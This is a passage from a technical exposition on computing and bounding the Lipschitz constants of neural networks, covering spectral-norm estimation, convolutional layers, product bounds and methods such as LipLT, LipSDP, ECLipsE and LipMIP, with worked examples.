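For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), this bound is 2, while the spectral norm is √2.

### Power iteration

Power iteration is the standard way to estimate a spectral norm. It starts with a random vector u of length 1. Each round multiplies u by W, multiplies the result by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns exchanged), and rescales to length 1 to get the new u. After each round, the estimate is ‖Wu‖.

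The method works because WᵀW has orthogonal eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W. Each round therefore multiplies the component of u along the i-th eigenvector by σᵢ². The component for the largest singular value, σ₁, grows relative to the others, so u turns towards that eigenvector. The component for the second-largest, σ₂, shrinks relative to it by a factor of (σ₂/σ₁)² per round, so convergence is slow when the two singular values are close.

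For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose norm is 2, starting from u = (0.6, 0.8) gives successive estimates of 1.442, 1.924 and 1.995. Starting from (0, 1) would keep the estimate at 1, however many steps we ran.

Each estimate from power iteration is the factor by which W stretches one particular vector, and the norm is the largest such factor. Power iteration therefore approaches the norm from below, and stopping early gives a number too small to be a Lipschitz constant. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) tested power iteration on 100 random 2000 × 1000 matrices. Full convergence took at least 90 rounds, and as many as 5,000 in some runs. The estimate was below the true norm at every recorded round.

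The same problem can make a correct upper-bound formula produce a value below the true norm. For one layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, a published upper bound came out at 2.03 when evaluated with power iteration. Power iteration applied directly to the layer gave 2.05, so the true norm is at least 2.05.

### An iteration that stays above the norm

Delattre and colleagues proposed Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces the matrix G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value. After k such steps, take the Frobenius norm and then its 2ᵏ-th root. The result is

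(σ₁^m + σ₂^m + …)^(1/m), with m = 2^(k+1).

The sum contains σ₁^m and no negative terms, so in exact arithmetic the result is never below σ₁. As m grows, the largest term dominates the sum. For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the bounds are √5 ≈ 2.236 before any step, 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two. The last bound and the last power-iteration estimate together place the norm between 1.995 and 2.001.

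If the matrix has r nonzero singular values, the bound exceeds the norm by a factor of at most r^(1/m). For r = 1,000 and ten steps, the bound is at most 0.34% too high. On the random matrices above, Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 steps. Repeated squaring makes the entries grow quickly, so the software rescales the matrix at each step and has to undo the rescaling at the end. Without that correction, the result is no longer an upper bound. The method also requires the matrix itself, whereas power iteration only requires a way to multiply by it.

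### Convolution as a matrix

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across its input. Each output is the weighted sum of the entries under the kernel. At the edges, part of the kernel extends past the input, and padding supplies the missing entries. Zero padding uses zeros, while circular padding takes entries from the opposite end of the input.

The layer is linear, so some matrix represents it. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, write this matrix out for a kernel of three weights and an input of four entries. With the kernel (−1, 2, −1), the rows are:

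| Output | Zero padding | Circular padding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (−1, 2, −1, 0) | (−1, 2, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −1, 2, −1) | (0, −1, 2, −1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, −1, 2) | (−1, 0, −1, 2) |

The l1 and l∞ constants are the largest column and row sums of absolute values, and both are 4 here. Image layers usually have several channels, meaning several numbers at each position. The l∞ constant is then the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights that feed any one output channel. If the kernel moves one position at a time, the l1 constant is the largest such sum for the weights applied to any one input channel. These formulas are exact when the input is at least as wide as the kernel, and upper bounds otherwise.

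With circular padding, the l2 norm of the convolution is exactly 4. The input (1, −1, 1, −1) produces the output (4, −4, 4, −4), which is four times as long, and the row and column sums give an upper bound of √(4 · 4) = 4. The kernel's length as a vector, √(1 + 4 + 1) = √6 ≈ 2.45, is too small because it only limits how much a single output can change, while each input entry affects three outputs.

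A kernel of p ones has Euclidean length √p, but convolution with it has operator norm p, as *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) points out. For a 3×3 kernel of ones, these are 3 and 9. Using the length in place of the norm in 20 such layers would make the product bound too small by a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

With many channels, the corresponding mistake is to take the spectral norm of the kernel flattened into a matrix with one row per output channel. This norm is a lower bound on the layer's norm when the input is large enough to hold the whole kernel, although *LFA applied to CNNs* (van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl, 2025) describes it as a loose upper bound. Grishina and colleagues prove the lower bound by noting that the flattened matrix is a submatrix of the layer's full matrix, and that removing rows or columns from a matrix never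 raises its norm. For (−1, 2, −1), the flattened matrix is a single row with norm √6.

### The exact norm for circular padding

Circular padding allows an exact calculation, because the layer only rescales waves. Take as input the wave whose entry at position x is e^(iθx), where θ is a multiple of 2π/n so that the wave closes up after n entries. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) turns it into

−e^(iθ(x−1)) + 2e^(iθx) − e^(iθ(x+1)) = (2 − 2 cos θ) e^(iθx),

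which is the same wave multiplied by 2 − 2 cos θ.

Every input is a combination of these n waves, which are at right angles to one another, so its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its waves. The layer multiplies each wave by its own factor. No input grows by more than the largest factor, and the wave with that factor grows by exactly that much. The norm is therefore the largest value of |2 − 2 cos θ|. When n is even, θ = π is an allowed value and the norm is 4. When n is odd, the norm is slightly less than 4 (3.62 for n = 5).

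With several channels, a wave has one amplitude per channel. The layer multiplies this vector of amplitudes by a small matrix

A(θ) = the sum of M_y e^(iθy) over the kernel's positions y,

where M_y contains the weights at position y. The layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among the matrices A(θ). For images there is one matrix for each pair of vertical and horizontal frequencies.

For a layer that maps 64 channels to 64 channels on a 32×32 image, the wave calculation replaces one 65,536 × 65,536 matrix, which has more than four billion entries, with 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64. Sedghi, Gupta and Long introduced this method for convolutional layers in 2019. For an n×n image with c channels, the number of operations grows like n²c²(c + log n), compared with n⁶c³ for a direct calculation. In 2025 van Betteray and colleagues removed the log n term by computing each A(θ) directly from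 the kernel's few weights.

The 2019 method computes all the singular values of each small matrix, although the Lipschitz constant depends only on the largest. Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the small matrices instead. Over all the layers of ResNet-18, their method took 0.039 seconds and the 2019 method took 185 seconds, with matching bounds. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) describes layers that store the wave factors themselves as their weights, so finding the norm takes almost no computation.

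### Upper bounds for zero padding

Most image networks use zero padding, for which the wave calculation is not exact. The circular norm for the same input size can be smaller than the zero-padding norm. For an input with three entries, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) has norm 3 with circular padding and 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41 with zero padding.

We can fix this by adding zeros to the end of the input until the kernel can no longer wrap around from one end of the original input to the other, then applying the circular layer and discarding the extra outputs. This gives the same result as zero padding. Adding zeros doesn't change the input's Euclidean norm, and discarding outputs can't increase the output's norm, a fact that *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses to keep its own certificates valid. The zero-padded layer's norm is therefore at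 most the norm of the circular layer on the longer input. For a kernel of width 3, one extra entry along each dimension is enough. Extending three entries to four gives a bound of 4, and extending four to five gives 3.62, which happens to be exact.

*Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) bounds the layer's norm by the largest norm of A(θ) over all angles θ, which doesn't depend on the input's size. For (−1, 2, −1) this bound is 4. The true norm approaches 4 as the input grows, and is already 3.991 for an input with 32 entries.

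*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends Gram iteration to zero padding without using waves. The method multiplies the layer's matrix by its transpose, which it does by sliding the kernel over a copy of itself. For example, the kernel (1, 1, −1) becomes (−1, 0, 3, 0, −1). The absolute weights of the original kernel add up to 3, which is the starting bound. Those of the new kernel add up to 5, and since each step squares the norm, the new bound is √5 ≈ 2.24. This already equals the largest wave factor, so further steps can't improve it. With many channels, the method also sums over channels. In tests on random 3×3 kernels with up to 32 channels, six steps gave the most accurate upper bounds of the methods compared, while 100 rounds of power iteration still gave estimates below the true norm.

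The same paper gives a correction factor for using circular norms with zero padding, or for computing on a small n₀ × n₀ input to bound the norm on a larger one. For k×k kernels it is

(1/(1 − α))^(1/2ᵗ), with α = 2ᵗ⌊k/2⌋/n₀,

where t − 1 is the number of Gram steps and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This α is half the value that the proof requires, and the result for larger inputs can fail. Take the 3×3 kernel formed by multiplying (−1, 2, −1) by itself in the two directions. With t = 1 and n₀ = 3, the largest wave factor is 9 and the corrected bound is 9√3 ≈ 15.6, but on a 4×4 input the norm is 16. Doubling α agrees with the theorem used in the proof, and requires an n₀ large enough to keep α below 1.

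Grishina and colleagues give a bound that is faster to compute, and the time it takes doesn't depend on the image size. They treat the kernel K as a four-dimensional array with height h and width w, and define its norm ‖K‖σ as the largest value obtained by multiplying the array by one unit vector in each dimension. For either kind of padding, the layer's norm is at most √(hw) · ‖K‖σ. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1), ‖K‖σ is the vector's length, √6, and multiplying it by √(hw) = √3 gives the valid bound √18 ≈ 4.24.

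However, Grishina and colleagues compute ‖K‖σ with a version of power iteration, which again approaches the true value from below and may settle on a value that isn't the largest. They recommend restarting it several times, but this still doesn't give a proven upper bound. The unit vectors must also be allowed to have complex entries, because they found a kernel for which real vectors give a value that is too small.

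Some layers have a stride, meaning they keep only every second or third output in each direction. Discarding outputs never raises the layer's norm, so any upper bound for the layer without a stride still holds.

### Combining the layers

Suppose a layer f has constant K₁ and the next layer g has constant K₂. If the input moves by d, the output of f moves by at most K₁d, and the output of g moves by at most K₂K₁d. The product of the layers' constants is therefore a constant for the whole chain, provided each layer's output is measured in the same norm as the next layer's input.

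Many networks also contain residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block φ has constant K, then x + φ(x) has constant 1 + K, because the two terms move by at most d and Kd. For branches that process the same input in parallel, with constants K₁ and K₂:

- adding their outputs gives K₁ + K₂
- joining their outputs into one longer vector gives √(K₁² + K₂²) in l2, and the larger of K₁ and K₂ in l∞

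Luo and colleagues extend these rules to any network without loops whose branches meet by addition. Their bound multiplies the constants along each route from the input to the output, then adds up the products. Where possible, they recommend splitting the network into successive blocks, bounding each block and multiplying the results. For a chain of residual blocks, this gives the same bound as adding up the routes, although they call it tighter. With two blocks, (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂) expands to 1 + K₁ + K₂ + K₁K₂, which has one term for each of the four routes. Working block by block takes less computation, since 50 blocks have 2⁵⁰ routes.

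The rule for residual connections can be loose even for a single block. The function x − ReLU(x) equals x for negative inputs and 0 otherwise, so its best constant is 1, but the rule gives 1 + 1 = 2. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, explain that the rule would give the same answer for an activation with slopes anywhere between −1 and 1, although ReLU's slopes are never negative. To tighten the bound, they split ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2 and merge the linear half with the residual connection. This leaves x/2 − |x|/2, whose constant is at most 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

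We can also merge the objective with the last layer. If w is the gap between the scores cᵢ and cⱼ, we subtract row j of the last weight matrix from row i and take the norm of the resulting row. This norm is at most √2 times the norm of the whole matrix, and often less.

### The product bound for the three-neuron network

For a plain chain of layers, the product bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices and the Lipschitz constants of the other layers. The three-neuron network first computes (x, x − 1, x − 2), so its first weight matrix W₁ is a column of three ones. It then applies the ReLUs, which have constant 1, and multiplies the result by the row W₂ = (1, −2, 2).

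| Norm | ‖W₁‖ | ‖W₂‖ | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | √3 | 3 | 3√3 ≈ 5.20 |
| l∞ | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| l1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The network's input and output are single numbers, for which all three norms are equal. All three products therefore bound the same constant, and we can use the smallest. The best constant is 1.

With K = 5, the evaluation w(1.5) = 0.5 proves only that the outputs on [0, 3] lie between −7 and 8, whereas K = 1 gave bounds of −1 and 2.

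### Where the excess comes from

The product bound assumes that each layer receives its input change in the direction it stretches most, but these directions usually do not line up from one layer to the next. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) doubles changes in the first coordinate, and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) doubles changes in the second. Both have norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but applying one after the other only doubles every vector's length. In the three-neuron network, the first layer can only produce changes along (1, 1, 1), while the output layer is most sensitive to changes along (1, −2, 2), which is nearly at right angles to (1, 1, 1).

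The scale of the neurons also affects the product. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but the matrix norms change. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, show that such rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network as large as we like. Rescaling can also lower the bound. In the three-neuron network, the best rescaling reduces the l2 product from 5.20 to 5, the sum of the absolute output weights.

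Most of the remaining excess comes from combinations of slopes that the network never has. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when its input is positive, which makes it active, and slope 0 otherwise. The network's slope is the sum of the active neurons' weights, which can be any selection from 1, −2 and 2. Its largest possible absolute value is 3, when only the neurons with weights 1 and 2 are active. Reaching the product of 5 would require counting the −2 as +2.

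Even the slope of 3 never occurs. The neurons switch on at 0, 1 and 2, so the neuron with weight −2 is always active before the last one. Of the eight combinations of active and inactive neurons, only four occur, with slopes 0, 1, −1 and 1. This depends on the biases. If we exchange the biases of the last two neurons, the function becomes

ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2),

which has slope 3 between 1 and 2. The weight matrices are the same as before, so no method that uses only the weights can prove a constant below 3 for the original network.

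Kuang and colleagues prove that this loss can grow with the width of a layer. They construct networks with one hidden layer of d neurons. The product bound for these networks is proportional to d, but the true constant can be anywhere from 0 to a value also proportional to d, depending only on the biases. They also give a two-neuron example with no biases, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). Its product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always 0 and the true constant is 0.

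### The gap in trained networks and its growth with depth

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues bounded the layer norms of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected layers. Although no bound exceeds 11, their product is about 793,000. AlexNet also has three max-pooling layers with 3×3 windows and stride 2, each with an l2 constant of 2, which raise the product to 6.3 million. With K = 6.3 million, a gap of 10 between the two highest scores guarantees that the prediction stays the same only if the input changes by less than about a millionth in l2 distance.

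We can estimate how far the product bound exceeds the network's best Lipschitz constant by comparing it with other bounds. The norm of the Jacobian at any input is a lower bound on the best constant, so the product is too large by at most its ratio to the largest norm found among sampled inputs. If another method proves a smaller upper bound, the product is too large by at least its ratio to that bound.

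Kuang and colleagues compared the product bound with tighter upper bounds on a three-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, trained on handwritten digits. The product bound was 26.78. Rescaling the neurons lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and a method based on semidefinite programming gave 17.88 in just under five minutes. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of that reduction. The product bound is therefore at least about 1.5 times the smallest valid Lipschitz constant, and possibly much more, since 17.88 is only an upper bound. They also cite earlier measurements on other networks, where the product bound was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

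A chain of ten copies of the three-neuron network, each taking the previous copy's output as its input, shows how such factors arise from depth. The slopes of each copy are 0, 1 or −1, so the best constant of the chain is still 1, but the l2 product bound is (3√3)¹⁰, which is more than 14 million. Each copy multiplies the bound by 3√3, or about 5.20, so the ratio of the bound to the best constant grows exponentially with depth. Residual connections don't prevent this, because 50 residual blocks with K = 1 have a product bound of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

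Small errors in the layer norms compound in the same way. Delattre and colleagues compared whole-network products computed from different layer bounds, with 100 rounds of power iteration as the reference. With a bound based on flattened kernels, the product was 88 times the reference for ResNet-18 and about 84,000 times for ResNet-152, though with a very large spread between runs. Over 152 layers, an average excess of less than 8% per layer is enough to produce a ratio of 84,000. With Gram iteration, the ratios were 1.47 for ResNet-18 and 1.92 for ResNet-152.

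Training can shrink the product bound. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) penalized the product bound while training a network that reconstructs images from radio signals, and the product fell from 215.6 to 25.5. They estimated the layer norms by power iteration, so a certificate based on 25.5 would first need upper bounds on those norms. Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound is a good constraint to train with. They replaced the usual activations with pairs of sines and cosines, whose combined slope is the same everywhere, and trained classifiers under a fixed limit on the product. At most of the limits they tested, these networks fitted the data better than networks built with four more elaborate methods.

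## Tighter bounds on a whole network's constant

The product bound takes almost no time to compute, but it can exceed the best constant by many orders of magnitude. Other methods give tighter bounds but need more computation, from a few extra matrix norms to many hours of search. None of them is both fast and accurate on every network, and proofs explain why.

### Why the best constant is hard to compute

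Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the l2 constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. They consider the problem of deciding, from the two weight matrices, whether the best constant is at most a given number ℓ. A fast algorithm for this problem could be used to minimise any concave quadratic function over a cube, which is known to be NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

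Even a rough estimate of the l1 and l∞ constants is hard to guarantee. Jordan and Dimakis relate these constants to the size of the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected, which is one of the hardest quantities to approximate. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true value for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. The unavoidable error factor is therefore almost proportional to the network's size.

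Both results concern the worst case. A fast method can still return a valid upper bound for every network, and the bound may be close to the true constant for many of them. An exact method can finish quickly on some networks.

### Letting every slope vary freely

The Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer is W₂ diag(s) W₁, where diag(s) is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. For ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, every slope lies between 0 and 1. The largest norm of this Jacobian over all combinations of slopes in that range is a valid Lipschitz constant, even if no input produces the combination that reaches it. This is how we got 3 for the three-neuron network.

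The norm is a convex function of the slopes, so it reaches its maximum with every slope at 0 or 1. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ such combinations. Scaman and Virmaux's method, SeqLip, cuts a deep network into pieces with one activation layer each, maximises over each piece separately and multiplies the results. Trying every combination is feasible for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy version that follows gradients towards the maximum. Its error was at most 1% wherever they could check it, but it may stop below the maximum, so its result isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

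Scaman and Virmaux also estimated how much the bound could improve. If each weight matrix stretches one direction far more than any other, and these directions are random, each activation layer lowers the bound by a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so its bound would be lower by a factor of π⁴, or nearly 100. Trained networks don't meet these assumptions exactly, and Scaman and Virmaux regard this figure as the best one can hope for.

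### LipLT: a bound from matrix norms alone

The split of ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2, which tightened the bound for a residual block, also works on a whole network. With one hidden layer,

f(x) = ½W₂(W₁x + b₁) + ½W₂|W₁x + b₁| + b₂,

where the bars take the absolute value of each entry. The first term is linear, and the absolute value has constant 1, so

K = ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖

is valid. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so K never exceeds the product bound. Fazlyab and colleagues named this method LipLT in 2023, and it works in any of the usual norms.

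For the three-neuron network, W₂W₁ = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. The bound is (1 + 5)/2 = 3 in l∞ and (1 + 3√3)/2 ≈ 3.10 in l2.

With two hidden layers and ReLU activations, the bound is the average of four numbers:

- ‖W₃W₂W₁‖
- ‖W₃W₂‖ ‖W₁‖
- ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂W₁‖
- ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖

LipLT averages over every way of splitting the chain of matrices into consecutive groups. A network with L hidden layers has 2ᴸ such groupings, but a recursion computes the average from about L²/2 norms.

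The full product is one of the 2ᴸ numbers, so LipLT improves on the product bound by at most a factor of 2 per hidden layer. For the chain of ten three-neuron networks, it lowers the l2 bound from 14 million to about 81,000, but the excess still grows exponentially with depth.

On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues computed a constant for the difference between each pair of class scores. The average was 266 with the product bound and 64 with LipLT. Treating each difference as its own objective also helped a lot, since bounding the whole score vector with LipLT and multiplying by √2 gave 420. At an l2 distance of 1.58, the product bound certified barely 1% of the test images and LipLT certified 63%. They had trained this network to have small LipLT bounds, so an ordinary network would do worse. They used power iteration for the norms, but a strict certificate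 needs upper bounds instead.

### LipSDP: one inequality per neuron

LipLT describes an activation layer by a single number. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds the l2 constant using a separate inequality for each neuron.

Take two inputs that differ by d. Let vᵢ be the resulting change in the input of neuron i, and zᵢ the change in its output. With one hidden layer, v = W₁d and the network's output changes by W₂z. If the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, then zᵢ lies between 0 and vᵢ, which is the same as

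zᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0.

For slopes between α and β, the inequality becomes (zᵢ − αvᵢ)(βvᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0.

To prove that K is valid, we need ‖W₂z‖² ≤ K²‖d‖². Choose a number tᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron, called its multiplier, and suppose that

K²‖d‖² − ‖W₂z‖² ≥ 2 × the sum of tᵢzᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ), with v = W₁d,

for all vectors d and z. Whenever the network can produce the changes d and z, the right side is at least 0. The left side is then at least 0 too, which is what we wanted.

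The supposition covers all d and z, including pairs the network cannot produce, and this makes it easy to check. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in d and z. It is never negative exactly when the symmetric matrix with block rows

(K²I, −W₁ᵀT) and (−TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂)

has no negative eigenvalue. Here I is the identity matrix and T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers. The entries are linear in K² and T, so finding the smallest K² is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard software can solve.

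For the three-neuron network, the multipliers 3, 6 and 6 prove K = 3:

9d² − (z₁ − 2z₂ + 2z₃)² ≥ 6z₁(d − z₁) + 12z₂(d − z₂) + 12z₃(d − z₃).

The two sides are equal at z = (d, 0, d). These changes satisfy all three neuron inequalities and move the output by 3d, so no smaller K can pass. If all the neurons must share one multiplier, the best bound is 3.10, the same as LipLT's bound in l2.

A deeper network needs one larger matrix that covers all its layers. The 2019 paper reports times for MATLAB on a nine-core computer. With one hidden layer and one multiplier per neuron, computing the bound took 5 seconds for 500 neurons and 12 minutes for 3,000. A network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons also took 12 minutes, but only after the researchers split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' constants. Sharing one multiplier within each layer cut the time for this network to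 under 4 minutes.

GELU and SiLU have negative slopes at some inputs, contrary to the paper's claim that every activation function used in deep learning has slopes of at least 0. The theorem still holds for a negative α, as Fazlyab and colleagues noted in 2023, so it applies to GELU networks with α = −0.13 and β = 1.13.

### The disproved multipliers

The 2019 paper also allowed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, which makes T non-diagonal. It presented this version, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate. The reasoning was that all neurons use the same activation function, so the slope restriction should also apply between two neurons:

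(zᵢ − zⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (zᵢ − zⱼ)) ≥ 0.

The slope restriction compares two points on one curve. Here, however, vᵢ and zᵢ are changes, and two neurons can start from different places on the curve. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The input of the first rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The input of the second rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The coupled expression is (0 − 1)((1.5 − 1) − (0 − 1)) = −1.5, which is negative. (They print −2 for twice this number, which should be −3, but any negative value disproves the claim.)

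The error can produce false constants. Pauli and colleagues built a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine curve, with a steepest slope near 1. Under the original theorem, any positive K, however small, would be a valid Lipschitz constant for this network.

In the three-neuron network, for example, all neurons receive the same change d, so the coupled inequality becomes −(zᵢ − zⱼ)² ≥ 0 and forces their outputs to change equally. The network's output would then change by (1 − 2 + 2)z₁ = z₁, and under the theorem, any K above 1 would count as a valid bound. Values below 3 are wrong for the version with the last two biases exchanged, which has the same matrices but a true constant of 3.

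The theorem is correct when T is diagonal, and Pauli and colleagues restate it in that form, but the coupled version is still in use. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) ran the original LipSDP software on a small network that predicts wine quality. The network's exact constant is 1.74, but the coupled version returned 1.30, while the version with one multiplier per neuron returned 1.84. On a network for bicycle rentals, the exact constant is 10,802 and the coupled version returned 5,895. Splittgerber doesn't explain these results, but the disproved inequality would account for them.

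### Choosing the multipliers by formula

Any non-negative diagonal T that satisfies the matrix condition is enough to prove that its K is a valid bound, even if another T would give a smaller K. A formula for T can therefore replace the solver. Syed and Hu (2025) show in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that one such choice of T gives the product bound.

*ECLipsE* (2024) introduced a better choice that works through the network one layer at a time. Its fastest version, ECLipsE-Fast, starts with M₁ = I and repeats two steps for each hidden layer k:

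1. Set λₖ = 1/‖WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ‖.
2. Set Mₖ₊₁ = 2λₖI − λₖ²WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ.

Let W be the last weight matrix and M the last of the matrices Mₖ. Then K = √‖WM⁻¹Wᵀ‖ is a valid l2 Lipschitz constant for the network.

Each Mₖ₊₁ defines an ellipsoid, zᵀMₖ₊₁z ≤ 1, that contains the change z in the output of layer k whenever the input changes by a distance of at most 1. The product bound instead uses a ball, which has radius √3 ≈ 1.73 in the three-neuron network. The ellipsoid also extends √3 along (1, 1, 1), but only √1.5 ≈ 1.22 at right angles to it. The output weights are nearly at right angles to (1, 1, 1), so the bound falls from 5.20 to √14 ≈ 3.74.

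Syed and Hu found that other multipliers sometimes give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast's. Multiplying λₖ by a number c between 0 and 2 keeps the bound valid. In the three-neuron network, c = 1.3 lowers the bound to 3.33, and the best choice, near 1.68, gives 3.10. They also derived formulas that give the neurons in a layer different multipliers. On a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-Fast gave 18.79 and the best of the new formulas gave 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bounds were 74.57 and 67.64. No formula gave the smallest bound on every network, and c = 1.3 loosened the bounds on the deep random networks. Since all the results are valid constants, we can compute several and keep the smallest.

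The slower version of ECLipsE solves a small SDP for each layer and gives tighter bounds. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) also speeds up LipSDP, but without losing accuracy. Neurons only interact with those in neighbouring layers, so most of LipSDP's large matrix is zero. The paper uses this to replace the one large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The speedup is greater for deeper networks.

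### Convolutions and sorting activations

LipSDP and ECLipsE can handle a convolutional layer by writing out its full matrix, but for images this matrix is very large. The 2022 paper on one-dimensional convolutional networks and the 2024 paper on general architectures, which supplied some of the pooling constants above, instead adapt LipSDP using dissipativity, a concept from control theory.

The GroupSort activation divides a layer's entries into groups and sorts each group. Each output depends on several inputs, so the inequality for a single neuron doesn't apply. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) gives inequalities that apply to GroupSort. Splittgerber tested this extension on three small networks with groups of two. Each bound took less than 0.02 seconds to compute, and the three were 3%, 11% and 97% above the exact constants.

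### Regional bounds

All the bounds so far hold for every input and ignore the biases, so none of them can go below 3 for the three-neuron network. If the inputs are restricted to a box, however, some neurons may never switch, and then their slopes are known.

To find these neurons, we compute a range for each neuron's input over the whole box. The ReLU has slope 1 if that range is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. We only need to allow the full range of slopes from 0 to 1 for the other neurons.

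On [0, 3], the first of the three neurons is always active, but the other two can switch. The network's slope is 1 − 2s₂ + 2s₃ with s₂ and s₃ in [0, 1], so it lies between −1 and 3, and the bound is still 3. On [0, 2], the third neuron is never active, so the slope is 1 − 2s₂, which lies between −1 and 1, and the bound is 1, the true value. On [2, 3], all three neurons are active and the slope is 1. A segment that crosses from one interval to the other has slope of magnitude at most 1 on both parts, so K = 1 is valid on all of [0, 3].

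In a deeper network, the uncertain slopes affect later layers. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, multiplies the layers' matrices while keeping a lower and an upper limit for every entry, which gives an interval for each entry of the Jacobian. Let U be the matrix of the largest absolute values in these intervals. The norm of U is a valid constant in any lp norm, because replacing the entries of a matrix and a vector with non-negative numbers at least as large in absolute value never shrinks the norm of their product.

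Intervals lose accuracy because they treat the Jacobian's entries as independent, although many depend on the same neurons. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) mentions two methods that improve on them. RecurJac (Zhang et al., 2019) bounds the Jacobian more tightly by analysing how successive activation layers combine. Shi et al. (2022) computed regional l∞ constants by combining bound propagation with splitting the region into parts.

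Xu and Sivaranjani's method adds regional information to LipSDP. It covers an l2 ball around a chosen input and gives each neuron its own limits α and β. Multiplying the ball's radius by a Lipschitz bound on the part of the network before a neuron limits how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre. This narrows the range between α and β, which tightens the bound for the next layer.

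For the three-neuron network, take the ball with centre 1 and radius 1, which is [0, 2]. The first neuron has α = β = 1 and the third has α = β = 0, so z₁ = d and z₃ = 0. With K = 1,

d² − (d − 2z₂)² = 4z₂(d − z₂),

which the second neuron's inequality makes non-negative. So LipSDP with regional slopes also proves the true value.

The running time grows linearly with depth, and Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional SDP methods. In their experiments, the bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrank, so it could be improved very little on very small balls. A box is less convenient because the smallest ball containing it is much larger than the box, and many more neurons may switch inside that ball.

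### LipMIP: exact constants by integer programming

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space. Its best constant on a region is therefore the largest norm among the Jacobians of the pieces inside that region. There may be exponentially many pieces, which makes this maximum hard to compute.

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, finds the largest norm with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets an unknown a that is 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't. If the neuron's input v has known limits l < 0 < u, the constraints

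v ≤ ua and v ≥ l(1 − a)

force a to match the sign of v. The Jacobian also contains products such as ay, where y is a number passed back from later layers, and four similar constraints express each of these products. The method gives the exact l1 or l∞ constant on a bounded region, for almost every choice of weights.

For the three-neuron network on [0, 3], the program maximises the size of 1 − 2a₂ + 2a₃. Setting a₃ = 1 requires x ≥ 2, which also makes the second neuron active, so a₂ = 1 and the slope is 1. The combination with slope 3 (a₂ = 0, a₃ = 1) therefore violates the constraints, and the maximum is 1.

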